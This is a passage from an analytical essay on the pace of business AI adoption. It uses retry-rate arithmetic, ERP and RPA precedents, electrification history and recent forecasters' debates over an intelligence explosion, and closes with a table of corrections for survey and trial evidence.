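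McKinsey's 2026 survey shows the same narrowing at larger organizations. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization used AI regularly and 47% said it was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, but only about two in ten said it was scaling AI agents. Use is also deepening more slowly than the headlines suggest. The share of organizations using AI in at least three functions rose from 51% to 56% in a year.

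### Failed projects and second attempts

Published failure rates describe attempts, while a diffusion forecast needs the share of firms that eventually succeed. Suppose 30% of attempts produce a working system, and every firm without one tries once a year. With *p* for the chance of success, the share of firms that have a working system after *n* years is:

share = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 70% of automation projects fail and every firm that has not yet succeeded tries once a year, 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of firms will have succeeded after five years. This assumes that firms keep trying after they fail. If half of the firms that fail give up each time, the share still trying shrinks to 35% of its previous size every year (0.7 × 0.5), and total adoption levels off.

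| After | Every failed firm tries again | Half of the failed firms give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 30% |
| 2 years | 51% | 41% |
| 3 years | 66% | 44% |
| 5 years | 83% | 46% |
| 10 years | 97% | 46% |

For a forecaster, the number of firms that try again after scrapping a project is more useful than the number that scrap one, but hardly any survey measures it. S&P's surveys, for example, record what share of its pilots a company scrapped but not whether it then started another for the same task.

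The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so a firm's chance this year doesn't depend on what happened last year, which is probably not quite true. A firm with disorganized data will probably fail for the same reason every time. If half of firms have a 55% chance at each attempt and the other half only 5%, the average first attempt still succeeds 30% of the time, but only 60% of firms have a working system after five years. On the other hand, firms learn and tools improve. If each firm's chance rises by ten points a year, from 30% to 70%, 97% succeed within five years.

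The cost of failed attempts also affects whether firms keep trying. At a 30% success rate, a firm needs 3.3 attempts on average to succeed. If each attempt costs $1 million and a working system brings $2 million in benefits, the promised return is 100%. But a firm that keeps trying until it succeeds spends $3.3 million on average, for a return of minus 40%. If a failed pilot instead costs only $100,000 because the firm can stop early, the average total cost falls to $1.23 million and the return is 62%. A technology with a bad record can therefore still spread quickly if failures are cheap.

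### What happened with ERP and RPA

Aral and colleagues mention in passing, without a source, that more than 75% of the global Fortune 1000 had implemented SAP's ERP software by 2002. Most of these companies bought R/3, which SAP had launched only ten years earlier. *Fortune* printed the 90% failure rate during that decade. If the adoption figure is roughly right, a forecaster who had treated the failure rate as a limit on diffusion would have been badly wrong about large companies.

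Firms didn't need many retries, because most of these "failures" were late or expensive projects that still produced a working system. If buyers cancel 20% of projects, near the top of Standish's range for purchased software, 96% of firms would have a system after two attempts. Birmingham's council also ended up with a system, but had to install it twice.

The year-2000 deadline helped ERP adoption by forcing many companies to replace old programs, whatever the return, and AI may not get similar help. The 75% figure covers only the largest companies and counts any firm that had the software, however much of its business ran on it. Adoption also came well before any clear rise in productivity.

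RPA bots were cheap enough for many companies to try, but Deloitte's surveys found very few that had scaled them up. A yes-or-no survey question would have counted HUD as an RPA user, though its bots together saved only about half of one employee's time. RPA is probably the closer precedent for AI tools that firms buy by the licence, because it shows that many firms can adopt a technology without using it for much of their work. It is a weaker precedent for agents, which can handle exceptions that stopped the bots.

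### The case for a slow spread

The standard historical example is the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990, when economists were asking why computers had not yet raised productivity. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the following decade.

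In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the building and the work as they were. The bigger gain came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new factories, and owners with sound steam plants had little reason to scrap them.

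A firm that gives staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the line shafts. Bonney and colleagues' finding that most users apply AI only to help with existing tasks fits this comparison, as does the productivity J-curve, in which firms pay to reorganize before they see the gains.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organizations and laws can change, so the largest effects will take decades. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They also argue that firms will adopt AI most slowly where errors are dangerous, because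 a system that is usually right is still hard to trust with such work. They cite an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in 2024, although about 40% of adults had used it.

Acemoglu also argues that early results may overstate AI's benefits because the first experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check, such as answering customers' routine questions. Harder tasks depend more on context and have no simple measure of success. Accounting for them lowers his estimate to about 0.53%.

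All three arguments treat the technology as largely fixed and focus on how fast people can adapt to it. That assumption was fair for motors in 1900 but is now the weakest part of the case. One of the two experiments behind Acemoglu's 27% was the customer support study described earlier, whose tool used GPT-3. If the saving on each task were twice as large, and firms found AI worthwhile for half of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the same equation would give 2.9%, which is more than four times his upper limit but still far below 16%.

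### The case for a fast one

AI models improve while a project is under way, whereas an ERP system or a bot does roughly what it did on the day the buyer installed it. In METR's fixed-task pilot, people with the newer model were nearly twice as fast. A company that had built its process around the older model could in principle have got some of that gain by switching models and retesting the process, which is much less work than starting over. This is the main reason to expect a second attempt at AI to go better than a second attempt at RPA.

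Users mostly pay for AI by subscription. A factory owner switching to electricity had to pay for motors and a new building before getting any return, and a typical ERP system in the 1990s cost its buyer about $15 million. A firm can buy office AI for $30 per user per month and cancel it. Individual staff can start without a project. Bonney and colleagues found that workers in some firms use AI for their tasks though the firm has not formally adopted it, which nobody could have done with ERP. Other costs remain, however, and they make up about two-thirds of the total in Forrester's Copilot model.

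Agents may cut the cost of integration. If they halved the 60% of an ERP budget that went to setup, installation and customization, a $15 million project would cost $10.5 million. Some companies are already forgoing software purchases because they can build the software with coding agents. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature for this reason, and the share was 41% among technology companies.

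But the failed projects described earlier seldom went wrong because of coding. Birmingham's managers launched a finance system with an untested ledger, and the professional-services firm McKinsey described discovered too late that its customers all had different requirements. Agents could help with both problems by running tests and searching old transactions for exceptions, but they can't yet settle which department gives up its own way of working. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs, including token charges, had limited their use of AI.

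The simplest evidence for fast diffusion is the growth in use. The Census figure rose by 42% in under 11 months, from 17.3% to 24.6%. Businesses surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected 22% to be using AI within six months, and the actual figure passed 22% in early August. The share of workers who use generative AI rose by 31% in the year to November 2025, and daily use grew at about the same rate, according to Allen, so not all the additional users were occasional.

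### Forecasters in November 2026

Much of the argument among forecasters is about what AI will be able to do, which is a separate question from how fast firms will adopt it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the two by distinguishing three claims: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Only the third is about diffusion, and someone could accept the first two and still doubt it.

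The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined those forecasting fast AI progress that month. Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Patel reasons that AI research will itself speed up once AI can do it. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam had made the opposite case in September in Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, which is sceptical of such self-improvement.

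On November 27 Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If "full automation" and "AGI" mean much the same thing, his timeline has shortened, since Patel lists a segment of an earlier episode with him as "AGI will take another 3 decades".

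Even Patel doesn't think current models can take over entire office jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says the models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness. This agrees with the deployers' record, and it makes his forecast depend on systems that don't exist yet.

The record of ERP and RPA projects offers little evidence about whether AI will become better than any human expert. If it did, much of that record would no longer help forecast diffusion, because the AI could also do the reorganizing that has slowed other technologies. Laws, contracts and people's willingness to hand over decisions would still take time to change.

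A forecaster who thinks AI could either stay an ordinary technology or cause an intelligence explosion should report the typical result and the chance of the extreme one separately, rather than combine them into one average. Suppose the productivity gain over ten years is 2% in the first case and 50% in the second (both figures are invented). With a 20% chance of an explosion, the average forecast is 11.6%, and with a 50% chance it is 26%, but neither case produces either of those gains. As with IT budgets, the average depends mostly on the extreme case.

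### How much to discount each kind of evidence

For ordinary diffusion, the evidence in earlier sections suggests some rough corrections. Most come from a single study each, so they are starting points.

| Evidence | How to use it |
|---|---|
| Project failure rates | Find out what counts as failure. Only abandoned projects belong in a retry calculation. |
| Planned project costs | Add 30% for ERP or 80% for IT projects in general, the average overruns in Flyvbjerg's records. |
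| Vendors' return studies | Keep the list of costs. Leave out extra sales and halve the time saved, which takes Copilot's 116% to about 1%. |
| Staff estimates of time saved | Cut by about a fifth for people who have a licence but don't use it. Where the estimate includes unused or unnecessary work, cut by more than half. |
| Executives' estimates of higher output | Divide by two or three, the gap between those estimates and the revenue and job changes the same people reported. |
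| Expected job cuts from AI | Multiply by 0.44, the share of such forecasts that came true in McKinsey's surveys. |
| Expected use of AI in six months | Accept, with a margin of two points. |
| Controlled trials | Trust the result for the tool and the staff tested, then multiply by the share of staff who will use it and the share of their work it covers. |

The corrections overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't apply all of them to one number. For example, an estimate of time saved that already excludes unnecessary work shouldn't be reduced for it again. Some corrections would raise a forecast, because executives may not know about tools that staff use privately, and nearly every trial tested a model that has since been replaced.

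The payroll evidence is most useful for long-range forecasts as a limit. A model that implies average effects above 2% on Danish pay and hours by the end of 2024 is wrong, but the records don't limit how large the effects could be by 2027.

### How fast a survey of pilots goes stale

Suppose a company runs a six-month pilot, answers a survey three months later, and the results are published three months after that. The report then describes a tool the company chose a year earlier. If better models arrive every four months, that tool is three versions behind, and it falls further behind as readers keep quoting the report's figures. Some of the pilots behind NANDA's 95% figure may date from early 2024, nearly three years ago.

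Measurements of the tools themselves become outdated just as fast. METR's two trials with software developers began six months apart and gave opposite estimates. Adoption figures become outdated more slowly, but a forecaster still using the Census's November 2025 figure of 17.3% a year later would have underestimated adoption by almost a third.

Some reasons for failure go out of date faster than others. Suppose 70% of pilots fail, half because the model isn't good enough and half because of poor data or unclear goals. If a newer model fixes all the model failures and none of the others, the failure rate falls to 35%. Then 88% of firms that try twice would have a working system, up from 51%. Survey data on why pilots failed therefore stays useful longer than data on only how many did. RAND's finding about misunderstood goals will probably stay true longer than its finding about problems that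 are too hard for AI.

The same distinction applies to a forecast of productivity. Take the 41% of American workers who used generative AI in late 2025, and suppose they saved 3% of their time, as Danish chatbot users reported. If half of that time became useful work, the gain for the whole workforce would be:

0.41 × 3% × 0.5 = 0.6%

This estimate matches the 0.6% implied by American finance chiefs' estimates for 2025, though the agreement may be luck. If 70% of workers use AI and each saves 9% of the week, the saving in email time among regular Copilot users in Microsoft's trial, the gain rises to 3.2%. Adoption and time saved can change within a year as tools and habits change, so a forecaster should update both whenever new data appear. The share of saved time that becomes output, set at 0.5 here, depends on how managers use that time, and nothing in the record suggests that a better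 model changes it.
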